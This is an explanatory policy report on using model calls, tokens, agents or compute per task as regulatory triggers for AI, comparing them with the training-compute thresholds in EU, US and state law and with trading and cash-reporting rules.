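# Call counts and compute per task as regulatory triggers for AI systems

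## What a regulatory trigger is and what could be counted

A regulatory trigger is a condition in a rule that imposes a duty, such as reporting, testing or review, on whoever meets it. For AI models, the usual trigger is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. But training compute alone no longer determines what a system can do. A finished model can compute for longer on each task, a program can call it hundreds of times and keep the best answer, and several copies can divide a job between them. These methods use inference compute, the operations that run a finished model, which a training compute threshold doesn't count. A law could instead set a fixed threshold for model calls, tool uses, agents, tokens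 or operations per task. Whether such a threshold would identify the right systems depends on how well the count tracks capability, and on who can know the count and when.

### Why lawmakers use numbers

Numerical triggers are common outside AI. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform with 45 million or more average monthly users in the Union must assess the systemic risks it creates. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins its ecological risk assessments by checking whether the concentration of a contaminant has crossed a set level, and studies the risk in depth only if it has. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites both as cases where regulators use a simple measurement to decide what to examine more closely. Crossing the threshold does not prove harm, because the number is a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for something hard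 to measure.

Some guidance and proposals instead describe the systems they cover in words, such as "advanced systems" or "systems with dangerous capabilities". *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, suggests that a compute figure could make clear when such provisions apply. Even critics of compute thresholds tend to want a number. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn argue in *Beyond FLOPs* that training compute thresholds will always include some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, but they accept the need for bright lines because a qualitative test with several parts would leave developers unsure whether the law covers them. When the European Commission wrote guidelines on which models count as general-purpose, it preferred a single compute figure that developers can estimate to a list of tasks or capabilities, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's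 *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

### Why training compute came first

Training compute has tracked capability, at least roughly. Researchers have found across many models that more training compute goes with lower loss, the error in a model's predictions. These patterns are known as scaling laws. Heim and Koessler argue that compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Each correlation is loose, so they call compute a very crude proxy for risk and recommend using it only as an initial filter, followed by closer tests of the model.

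Training compute is also measurable. A developer can calculate it from the size of the model and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends that developers report both figures, since a large gap between them would point to an error or false reporting. A cloud company could check the hardware figure without seeing the model.

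A regulatory trigger's timing matters as much as its accuracy. Large training runs cost millions of dollars and companies plan them in detail, so they can calculate the total training compute before the model exists. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer can be sure of crossing a threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins, though they rely on limited public information about how companies work.

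The same study warns that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, partly because systems such as OpenAI's reasoning model o1 use more compute at inference. This matters for a threshold because, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a developer could move spending from training to inference and obtain an equally capable system with less training compute. In the summer of 2024, before OpenAI released o1, Heim and Koessler expected improvements after training to have limits. They estimated the gain from such methods at up to 5 to 20 times the training compute, and thought it unlikely that a model could advance several generations that way.

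### Five quantities in one assignment

Suppose a company gives its coding system a large repair job. A lead agent reads the fault report and hands parts of the work to three helpers. The four agents run inside a scaffold, the software around a model that arranges its calls, tools and memory. In each round of an agent's work, the model produces a response, a tool runs, and the result is added to the conversation. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, recorded this pattern for eight models on 500 real software faults. In their set-up, the whole conversation so far goes back into the model each round.

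Let each agent run for 100 rounds, and let each round add 2,500 tokens to its conversation. Every call except an agent's last leads to one tool invocation (the lead's instructions to its helpers also pass through a tool). The job then has five different sizes:

| Quantity | One unit | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | A model running in a loop in which it chooses actions, uses tools and sees the results | 4 |
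| Model calls | One request to a model and the response to it | 400 |
| Tool invocations | One use by a model of an outside program, such as a search engine or a code runner | 396 |
| Tokens | One word piece that a model reads or writes | about 50 million |
| Operations | One floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step | about 10¹⁹ |

The token figure looks disproportionately large because each call re-reads the conversation so far. An agent's first call involves 2,500 tokens, its second 5,000 and its hundredth 250,000. The sum is 12.6 million for one agent and about 50 million for the team, although the four conversations contain only one million tokens of distinct text. Token use therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds. *FlowPlan* (2026) describes the same mechanism for coding agents in general, with token use rising with both the number of calls and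 the amount of earlier text in each. Bai and colleagues found that agents repairing software used over a thousand times as many tokens as models answering a single coding question or chatting about code. Averaged over runs and models, the problem that used the most tokens took about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest, so 50 million represents a heavy job.

The five sizes do not all change together. If one agent did all 400 rounds, using a model able to hold a million tokens at once, the number of agents would fall from four to one, the number of calls would stay the same, and the number of tokens would rise to 200 million. A scaffold that trimmed old text from the conversations would reduce the number of tokens but not the number of calls.

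Operations are the closest unit to what existing law measures. Compute per task is the total number of inference operations used on one task, across every call and agent. Engineers more often work with a token budget, the maximum number of tokens a system may use on one task.

### From tokens to operations

The number of operations a model performs can be estimated from the number of tokens it processes. Processing a token in a forward pass takes about 2 operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Active parameters are those used for a given token, which in mixture-of-experts models are only some of the total. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, used this count and multiplied it by three for training, which also requires working backwards through the calculation to adjust the parameters. Training therefore takes about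 6 operations per active parameter per token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) still uses the factor of 6 for training and counts generating text as a single forward pass.

For a model with 100 billion active parameters, the coding job comes to

2 × 10¹¹ operations per token × 5 × 10⁷ tokens = 10¹⁹ operations.

A training threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a million times larger than the coding job's 10¹⁹. At the peak speed Heim and Koessler quote, one Nvidia A100 chip would finish 10¹⁹ operations in about nine hours. They put the cost of 10²⁵ training operations at about 7 million dollars, so at the same rate the coding job would cost about 7 dollars.

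Two corrections apply, in opposite directions. The rule leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) writes the cost per token as

2N + 2 × layers × context length × width,

where N is the number of parameters and width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. Take a model of 100 billion parameters, all of them active, with 80 layers and a width of 10,240. Its attention term reaches the size of 2N at a context of about 122,000 tokens. The average call in the example is about that long, so the estimate could as much as double.

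Caching has a much larger effect in the opposite direction. Providers can store the results of processing a conversation and reuse them at the next call. *FlowPlan* points out that this lowers the price but not the number of tokens. It does reduce the number of operations, so *Agentic-imodels* (2026) reports fresh and cached tokens separately and warns against treating the two as comparable compute. With perfect caching, the coding job would fully process only its one million distinct tokens. That is 2 × 10¹⁷ operations before attention, a fiftieth of the first estimate. A threshold in tokens and a threshold in operations can therefore give very different results for the same work.

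On any of these figures, a single task uses far less compute than training. A million tasks of this size, at the uncorrected estimate, add up to 10²⁵ operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that total inference compute for a widely used system can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude, even though each request is small. A rule on inference compute would therefore have to specify whether it means compute per task or the total over all tasks. Compute per task measures how much processing goes into one problem, and could serve as a proxy for what the system can achieve on it. The total mostly measures how much people use the system, so a model that answers a billion easy questions may have a huge total without ever attempting anything dangerous.

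### What a good trigger has to do

Heim and Koessler judge training compute by whether it tracks risk, is easy to measure, is hard to circumvent, can be measured before development and deployment, can be verified by outsiders, and rises with the cost of development, so that the burden falls on companies able to bear it. When they compare training compute with other metrics, they also consider how often regulators would have to update the threshold.

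Cost is a poor guide for a count in use. Training at 10²⁵ operations takes a budget that few organisations have, whereas anyone with a few dollars can run the coding job above. A limit on compute per task would need to be far higher before it spared small users by itself. Outside verification belongs with measurement, since a figure that nobody else can check is of little use to a regulator. That leaves five tests for any proposed count:

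- It tracks risk, so that a higher count usually goes with a more capable or more dangerous system.
- The people under the duty can measure it, and an outsider can check their figure.
- Someone knows it early enough to act on it.
- It resists repackaging, so that nobody can lower the count by dividing or bundling the same work differently.
- It keeps its meaning over time, so that the same number stands for roughly the same capability some years later.

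Training compute is hard to reduce by repackaging the work because, with a given method, a developer who uses less of it gets a weaker model. Tool invocations are easier to reduce because an agent can put ten commands into one script, turning ten invocations into one with no loss of ability. Thresholds for every candidate measure, including training compute, can become outdated. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms contributed the equivalent of a doubling of training compute about every nine months.

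### Known before release, or met in use

A threshold on training compute applies to a model before anyone outside the company has used it, so a regulator can ask for tests or tighter security while there is still time to delay the release. Calls, tool invocations, agents, tokens and operations per task can be counted only once somebody runs the model, and by then it is usually on the market.

Heim and Koessler discuss the number of users, a metric with the same weakness. They rate it easy to measure, hard to circumvent, and useful against some risks, such as accidents that grow with the number of people affected. But they exclude it as an initial filter before deployment because the number is not yet known. They argue that regulators need measures that work in advance for harm that is large and irreversible.

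Forecasts of use could narrow the gap, but current ones are weak. Bai and colleagues had agents inspect a coding problem and estimate their own token consumption before starting. The estimates correlated with actual use at 0.39 at best, and every model guessed too low. Repeated runs of one agent on one problem also differed. The most expensive of four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and up to 30 times as much in extreme cases. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), however, reports that a cheap probe can predict the cost of a new coding task. That would help a company that wants a warning before an expensive job, but not a regulator before release, when the tasks are still unknown. A budget cap is more certain than a forecast because whoever sets it knows the maximum before the work begins, but it also applies to a particular service rather than to the model.

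The duty may also fall on someone other than the developer. A training-compute trigger puts it on the developer, who ran the training. In the coding example, the developer of the model supplied 400 responses, the company that runs the scaffold decided to use four agents, and a customer may have chosen how long they should work. Users can raise the count without special access. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of sending the same prompt many times and selecting the best result, which multiplies the total compute without changing the compute of each request. Holding the developer responsible would make it answer for choices that other people made after the sale. A rule for deployers or users would cover far more parties, many of them small, and each would first have to decide where one task ends and the next begins. If the developer has published the model's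 weights, the calls run on other people's machines and the developer has no count to report.

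## What existing laws count

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act use training compute as their trigger, as did President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. None of the four sets a threshold based on model calls, agents, tool invocations or compute per task. The EU does count some of the inference used to make a model as training compute, and companies that sign its code of practice have to consider inference compute when they assess a model.

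### The training thresholds

Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that they do once the model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were developing.

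The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe the procedure for models that cross the threshold. A developer estimates total training compute before its large pre-training run begins and notifies the Commission within two weeks if the estimate is above 10²⁵. If the estimate is lower, the developer keeps track of the total, including any training after release. It may argue in its notification that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, but it has to prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the claim. The Commission advises developers to include any information that bears on capability, such as the tools they expect the model to use and the length of text they expect it to handle. Expected use can therefore affect a model's classification, but under this procedure only once its training compute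 has met the threshold.

The Commission uses two other training figures. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations only to transcribe speech is outside the rules, for example, because its range of tasks is narrow. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Building a scaffold takes no training compute, so a company could wrap a bought-in model in software that calls it a thousand times per task without becoming a provider under this rule, even if the finished system could do much more than the model alone.

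In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also required companies to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of that size could perform 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days, or complete ten of the coding jobs described earlier every second, at 10¹⁹ operations each. A capacity threshold thus identifies hardware that can both train and run models, although the order's wording concerned clusters for training. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

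California and New York kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and added a test of company size. California's SB 53 counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the developer. Its heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's legislature first passed a bill with a test based on compute spending, and later amendments replaced that with a revenue test like California's.

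| Instrument | What it counts | Whom it binds | What follows | Treatment of inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 (in application since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026) | More than 10²⁵ training operations | Providers of general-purpose models | Notification, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Includes inference that produces private training data; leaves out customers' use |
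| EU AI Act, Annex XIII (same dates) | Several criteria, among them training compute and numbers of users | Providers whose models the Commission designates | The same duties, apart from notification | Lists tools and autonomy as considerations; has no inference figure |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked January 2025) | More than 10²⁶ training operations, or 10²³ for biological models; clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second | Developers and owners of clusters | Reports to the federal government | No inference threshold; the cluster figure measures capacity |
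| California SB 53 (in effect since January 2026) | More than 10²⁶ training operations; revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Developers of frontier models | Transparency and incident reports; a published safety framework from large developers | No inference threshold |
| New York RAISE Act (takes effect January 2027) | More than 10²⁶ training operations; revenue above $500 million | Large developers of frontier models | Published safety protocols; incident reports within 72 hours | No inference threshold |

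California regulates one kind of use, developers' internal use of their own models, without counting it. Large developers must assess the catastrophic risks of such use and send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A company running thousands of agents on its own research would have this duty because of how it trained the model and how much it earned, regardless of the number of agents.

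### Numbers of users

The Commission can use the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act to designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute is below 10²⁵. *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reproduces the annex. The first criteria are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set and the amount of training compute. Later ones cover the model's autonomy, the tools it can access and its number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. The number of registered end users is also a criterion, but the annex sets no threshold for it.

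These user numbers are the only systemic-risk criteria in the Act that count anything about a model in use, and they measure reach. A laboratory that used its best model only internally, in large teams of agents, would have no registered business users to report. Unlike the figure in Article 51, the 10,000 figure feeds into a Commission decision about a particular model, so an unsuitable result need not impose any duty. A threshold on calls would be easier to defend in that role than as an automatic trigger.

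The Commission can change the Act's compute threshold and add indicators through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, so an indicator based on inference would not necessarily need a new statute. Recital 111, in the text published by Mishcon de Reya, calls for thresholds that strongly predict a model's generality, capabilities and risk, and for benchmarks to supplement the compute figure. An inference indicator would have to meet the same standard of prediction. The chairs who drafted the code of practice wrote, in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the systemic-risk duties, and that the 10²⁵ threshold might soon stop serving its purpose.

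### Inference inside the training figure

Recital 111 also defines cumulative training compute. It includes computation for activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as synthetic data generation, in which a model produces training material. Under the European Commission's guidelines, developers must therefore count the forward passes (inference) that generate any training data that is not publicly accessible. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, all 100 count, because the developer needed all of them to find those ten.

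Selection of this kind can make inference the larger part of "training" compute. Suppose that one model both generates the data and learns from it, and that the developer keeps one sample in ten. At the rates given earlier, each token kept then costs

10 × 2 = 20 operations per parameter to generate, and 6 to train on.

Inference makes up 77% of the total. Generating samples takes more compute than training on them whenever the developer keeps fewer than one in three and trains on each kept sample only once.

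AlphaGo Zero, an older program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, searched through possible continuations before choosing each move. Erben and colleagues, in their Joint Research Centre study, estimate that generating a move took 5.4 × 10¹³ operations and training on it took 10¹¹, so the search used 540 times as much compute as the learning. They would count all of it, because the program's current state determined which positions it produced and those positions then changed its parameters.

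The Commission leaves several other kinds of computation out of the total:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and red-teaming, where testers try to make a model misbehave
- failed experiments whose results the developer discards
- training the "parent" model in distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs
- training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning.

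The exemption for public data could change a model's legal position without changing the model. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ operations for training and 3 × 10²⁴ to generate a private data set. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. If the same data set were publicly accessible, the count would fall to 8 × 10²⁴. The Commission exempts public data because synthetic text on the open internet may be indistinguishable from everything else there. But once the training figure includes inference, developers can change even that figure somewhat by arranging the same work differently.

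Erben and colleagues propose counting only computation that updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. They would exclude data that could just as well train a different model, as human writing is excluded, although they acknowledge that the recital names synthetic data generation. One of their reasons is that compute is hard to attribute. UltraFeedback, a data set of graded answers, drew on 17 models, many of them closed systems whose compute use is undisclosed. A developer that buys answers from such a system knows exactly how many calls it made and how many tokens it received, but without knowing the model's size, it can only guess the number of operations, which is the legally relevant figure. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%.

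They also suggest that developers need not track minor operations in detail if these total less than 20% of training compute. Their example is a late training stage in which Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI, learned from pairs of better and worse answers. That stage took about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the 4 × 10²⁵ used in the original training, yet it raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. Such a gain is hard to explain if capability simply depends on the number of operations. They would therefore let regulators ask for details of small operations that matter to risk.

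Computation for a search counts toward the total when a developer uses the search to make training data, but not when it runs for a customer after release, even if the model and the number of operations are identical. Erben and colleagues defend this boundary by arguing that other companies apply such methods downstream, where a threshold aimed at developers does not apply. They add that a combined measure of training and downstream inference could still be useful in some contexts. They also would not add up the training compute of models in an ensemble, where software picks the best model or the best answer for each request. They think an ensemble of models without high-impact capabilities is unlikely to have such capabilities itself. They cite no experiment for that judgement, and the treatment of multi-agent systems depends on it.

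### Inference in the Code of Practice

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) deals with inference more directly, and one of its provisions comes close to an inference trigger. The code is voluntary, and developers of systemic-risk models can sign its safety chapter as a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to running light evaluations, such as automated tests, at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. They may define these points by time, training compute, development stage, user access, inference compute or "affordances", meaning what the model has access to and can act on.

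A company could decide to repeat its tests each time it raised its coding agent's maximum token budget tenfold. This trigger is weak for a regulator because the company chooses what to measure and where to set the threshold. Inference compute is only one of six examples, so the company can choose something else. Crossing the threshold leads to a light test by the company and does not change the model's legal class. But the company must describe and justify its trigger points in a safety framework and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy. Regulators could learn from these documents whether anyone has found a workable inference threshold.

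The code's recitals also call for risk assessments to cover the reasonably foreseeable setting in which a model operates, including the system architecture, the software around the model and the computing resources available at inference. An appendix lists possible sources of systemic risk, among them access to tools and other AI models, computational power, the ability to run in parallel, the number of users, and interactions with other AI systems. The list includes nearly everything that a call or agent count might measure, but it gives no numbers for any of it.

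For the full evaluations before release, the amount of inference is one of the test conditions. Signatories must use methods that draw out what a model can do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), these methods must match the abilities of potential misusers and the context in which the developer expects people to use the model, for example by adapting test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolding and tools. The institute found reports of such adaptation in tests of cyber capabilities, with flexible token limits, and in tests involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some of the latter used a "pass@5" score, which counts a question as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

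These details can affect whether a model is released, because the code ties release decisions to capability. The code (Samwald et al.) requires signatories to define measurable capability tiers for specified risks, such as cyberattacks, and to proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. A model given one short attempt at a test may be placed in a lower tier than if it were given five long ones. Signatories must therefore add a safety margin for tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability and for improvements made after the assessment. They must also report to the AI Office how they ran each relevant evaluation. Companies can thus use inference compute to test whether a model is dangerous without a token threshold set in advance.

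### Lower limits in a draft treaty

A training threshold can trigger a ban instead of tests and reports. The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, published a draft treaty in November 2025 under which states would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's figure. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ could go ahead under monitoring.

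The draft has a separate limit of 10²³ operations for post-training, the training that follows a model's main run. Developers use this stage to teach models to reason at length and to work as agents. A limit there would restrict how well a model learns to use extra inference, and the authorities would not have to count customers' calls.

The treaty would also bring clusters of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, under supervision. Erben and colleagues put the peak speed of one H100 at close to 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 16 of them could in theory complete the 10¹⁹-operation coding job in about ten minutes. A cluster just below the limit would be far too slow for frontier training but could still run a lot of agent work.

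### Message rates in financial markets

EU law on high-frequency trading, in which computers place and cancel orders at great speed, has a trigger that resembles a limit on model calls. Under Article 19 of Delegated Regulation 2017/565, a firm has a high message rate if it sends on average at least 2 messages per second for any single financial instrument on a trading venue, or at least 4 per second for all instruments on that venue. A message is an order, a quote or a cancellation. Over an 8.5-hour trading day, 2 messages per second adds up to about 61,000.

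The rate is one of three conditions in the definition. The other two are infrastructure designed to reduce delays, such as computers housed next to the exchange's own, and a system that decides on individual orders without human intervention. A firm that meets all three must keep detailed, time-sequenced records of its orders, and it loses an exemption that lets some firms trade with their own money without a licence.

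EU legislators chose absolute numbers for legal certainty, since a firm and its supervisor can both compare a rate with a fixed figure. The European Securities and Markets Authority, which advised on the rule, had also considered a relative test based on how quickly a firm cancelled or changed its orders compared with other traders. Under that test, a firm's status could change because its competitors had become faster.

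Firms' responses are much less well documented than the rule itself, so the case offers little evidence about avoidance in practice. The count normally covers only a firm's trading on its own account, but to prevent some avoidance, the drafters included other messages if the firm has arranged its trading technique to avoid that category. The rule still leaves a gap because the thresholds apply to each venue separately. A firm that sends 3 messages per second across all instruments on each of two venues stays below the threshold of 4 on both while sending 6 in total.

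The EU's way of measuring message rates would carry over to AI fairly well. Trading venues receive every message and must, on request, give firms monthly estimates of their average rate over the previous twelve months. A company that sells access to a model similarly receives every call, so it could count them without relying on the customer's records. A long averaging period would prevent one busy afternoon from changing a customer's legal status. It would also be useful for an AI rule to combine conditions, like the EU's. It could require both a high number of calls and the absence of human approval for each action, which would exclude a popular chat service that makes many calls but leaves each decision to a person.

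Counting messages works better for regulating high-frequency trading than counting model calls would for regulating AI. Exchanges define what a valid order looks like, and two small orders are two messages whoever sends them. A model call has no standard size, and a developer can rearrange a scaffold to do the same work in fewer calls. The message rate also directly measures the regulated activity, because trading at high frequency means sending many messages, whereas a call count would only be a proxy for what the system can achieve. A supplier's count also wouldn't cover models with published weights.

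### Cash reports and split payments

American banks have to report cash transactions above 10,000 dollars, and a report does not imply wrongdoing. The reports were meant to give investigators of tax evasion and organised crime a record of large cash dealings. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, the Treasury set the threshold in 1972, when it was close to the yearly income of a typical American family.

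Customers responded by splitting their payments. Someone with $27,000 in cash could make three deposits of $9,000 at different banks, and no bank would see a reportable transaction. In 1986, Congress made structuring, or breaking up transactions to evade the report, an offence. The regulations also require a bank to add together cash transactions on the same business day if it knows they are by or for the same person.

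Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a casino in Reno 160,000 dollars and arrived with 100,000 in cash. When the casino told him that it would have to report the payment, he went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques, each for less than 10,000 dollars. He was convicted of structuring the purchases to avoid a report, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 1994 because prosecutors had not proved that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress changed the law the same year. Prosecutors must now prove that a defendant meant to evade the report, but no longer that the defendant knew structuring was illegal.

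Banks adapted by automating the work, and the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network received about 20.8 million cash reports in the 2023 financial year. The number is so high partly because the reporting threshold stayed at 10,000 dollars for more than half a century while prices rose more than sevenfold, so the rule came to cover much smaller sums in real terms. A fixed threshold on compute per task could likewise come to cover more ordinary users as they used more compute for each task. Better algorithms would have the opposite effect, because dangerous tasks that once exceeded the threshold could fall below it. Erben and colleagues describe similar opposing pressures on training thresholds and recommend reviewing the figure twice a year.

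An AI law could adopt the rule on adding transactions together by treating all calls by one customer on one project as a single task. It could also prohibit dividing a project to stay below the threshold. The model's supplier would need to know who its customers were and which calls belonged together. Banks already have to identify their account holders, and a bank can add up a day's deposits without knowing what the money is for. For AI, the natural period is the task, which might last a minute or a month. If a customer used three suppliers, each would see only part of the count, as Ratzlaf's banks did.

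Proving purpose would be harder still. Cash deposits just below $10,000 at several banks on one day look suspicious, though some have innocent explanations. But engineers routinely divide work between agents, shorten conversations and combine tool invocations to save money or improve results. Adding up the parts is also less informative for inference than for deposits. Three deposits of $9,000 total $27,000, but three agents with a third of the token budget each may achieve more or less than one agent with all of it. A rule that added their tokens together would measure the total compute correctly but could still overstate or understate what the system was able to do.

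## What theory says about extra calls and extra compute

The effect of a given number of calls depends on how the system uses them. It may attempt one problem many times and either keep an answer that passes a test or take a vote among the answers, or it may carry out a long series of steps. Given a few assumptions, simple probability models describe all three cases exactly. A rougher model, fitted to experiments, describes how far extra inference can replace training.

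### Repeated attempts with a perfect checker

Suppose a model solves a problem on any one call with probability p, each call is independent of the others, and a checker accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one. The system fails only if all its calls fail. After k calls, its chance of success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The pass@5 scores that some safety tests report estimate this quantity for k = 5.

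If a model has a 1% chance of completing a task on each independent call, a single call almost always fails, but at least one of 100 calls succeeds 63% of the time. Gains of this size are the best argument for regulating calls, because a model that looks harmless when tested with one call may complete a harmful task for anyone who pays for 100. But a model with a 50% chance per call needs only 7 calls to reach 99%. A duty that began at 100 calls per task would therefore apply to the weaker model, at 63%, but not to the stronger one, at 99%.

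| Chance of success on one call | Calls for 50% success | Calls for 90% success | Calls for 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

When the chance p that a single call succeeds is small, the number of calls needed to reach a given overall success rate is nearly proportional to 1/p. A developer that makes its model ten times as likely to succeed on each call can reach the same overall rate with about a tenth as many calls. Among systems that perform equally well, the ones with the highest call counts therefore have the weakest models. Call counts correctly rank different uses of a single model, because more calls never lower the chance of success in this setting, but a law would also have to rank different models.

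Records of actual use would make the problem worse. Most systems would stop at the first correct answer, which takes 1/p calls on average. The weaker model would make about 100 calls per solved problem and the stronger one about 2. If the operator capped each task at 100 calls, the weaker system would average 63 calls per task, because it would often succeed before reaching the cap. A rule would have to specify whether it counts the calls a system is allowed to make or the calls it actually makes.

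Real tasks also vary in difficulty. If p is 0.5 for a third of the problems in a set, 0.01 for another third and zero for the rest, the system solves 17% of the set with one call per problem, 54% with 100 and 67% with 1,000. More calls after that achieve nothing, because the model cannot solve the remaining problems.

An imperfect checker also limits the value of extra calls, and the limit depends on how good the model is to begin with. Suppose the checker accepts all correct answers and 1% of wrong ones. With p = 0.01, each call has a 1% chance of producing a correct answer and a 0.99% chance of producing a wrong answer that passes. The first answer to pass is then right only about half the time, however many calls the system makes. With p = 0.5, it is right 99% of the time.

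Few tasks have answers that are easy to check reliably. In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a study from the research organisation Epoch AI, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) found very large gains from repeated attempts only in programming and formal mathematics, where software can test an answer. Some dangerous tasks probably also allow easy, reliable checks. For example, someone trying to break into a computer can test each attack on a copy of the target. Someone looking for a way to make a pathogen would need laboratory work to check each suggestion, so a thousand candidate answers would be much less useful.

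### Majority votes

Without a checker, a system can ask the same question several times and return the most common answer. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) studies this method in a simple setting where each question has two possible answers and each call is independent. A question is "easy" if a single call is right more than half the time, and "hard" if it is right less than half the time. Adding calls makes the majority answer more likely to be right on easy questions but more likely to be wrong on hard ones.

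Suppose 80% of questions are easy, with a chance of 0.85 that one call is right, and 20% are hard, with a chance of 0.4. Accuracy over the whole set rises and then falls:

| Calls per question | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 40% | 76% |
| 3 | 94% | 35% | 82% |
| 9 | 99% | 27% | 85% |
| 21 | nearly 100% | 17% | 83% |
| 101 | nearly 100% | 2% | 80% |

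As the number of calls grows without limit, accuracy approaches 80%, the share of questions that are easy. A trigger at 100 calls would apply to this system when it makes 101 calls and gets 80% right, but not when it makes 9 calls and gets 85% right.

The location of the peak follows from the effect of adding two votes. Start with an odd number of votes, 2m − 1. Two more can change the result only if the leading answer is ahead by one and both new votes go to the other answer. Let C be the number of ways in which the first votes can split m to m − 1. The new pair turns a wrong result into a right one with probability C × pᵐ⁺¹(1 − p)ᵐ, and a right result into a wrong one with probability C × pᵐ(1 − p)ᵐ⁺¹. Subtracting gives the net gain:

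C × [p(1 − p)]ᵐ × (2p − 1).

Chen and colleagues derive the same expression using beta functions. The gain is positive when p is above 0.5 and negative when p is below it. The gain shrinks toward zero as m grows, because close votes become rarer, and shrinks faster the further p is from 0.5.

In the example, p(1 − p) is 0.1275 for easy questions and 0.24 for hard ones. Two more votes raise overall accuracy as long as

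0.8 × 0.7 × 0.1275ᵐ > 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.24ᵐ.

The two sides are equal at m = 4.17, so the last worthwhile pair is at m = 4, which takes the system from 7 votes to 9. That pair gains 0.52 percentage points on easy questions and loses 0.46 on hard ones. The next pair gains 0.24 and loses 0.40, because by then the system answers nearly all the easy questions correctly, while the vote on many hard ones is still close enough for extra votes to turn a right answer wrong.

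Accuracy rises at first only if easy questions are common enough for the first pair of extra votes to help, which with these probabilities means more than 35% of the set. Chen and colleagues give the same boundary in their theorem, but the inequality appears to be reversed. As printed, accuracy would rise and then fall only when the share of easy questions is below that boundary. Their simulations support the direction derived here. With the same two probabilities and easy shares of 40%, 50% and 60%, accuracy peaked at 3, 4 and 5 calls.

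Other mixtures produce different curves. Suppose 40% of questions are easy, with p = 0.85, and the model is right only 10% of the time on the others. Accuracy starts at 40%, dips to about 39% at three calls and then climbs back towards 40%. Making 100 times as many calls therefore barely changes this system's accuracy.

Chen and colleagues also tested a real model, GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. They collected 400 answers to each question in four multiple-choice tests, then drew samples of different sizes from those answers and took the majority answer in each. On AVERITEC, a set of 500 claims to check against evidence, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of calls went from 2 to 1,000. A single call gave the right answer 67% of the time on one easy question. On one hard question, it was right 34% of the time and gave a particular wrong answer 56% of the time, so a large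 enough vote would nearly always be wrong. In their conference slides, *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, 47% of the questions in a physics test count as hard.

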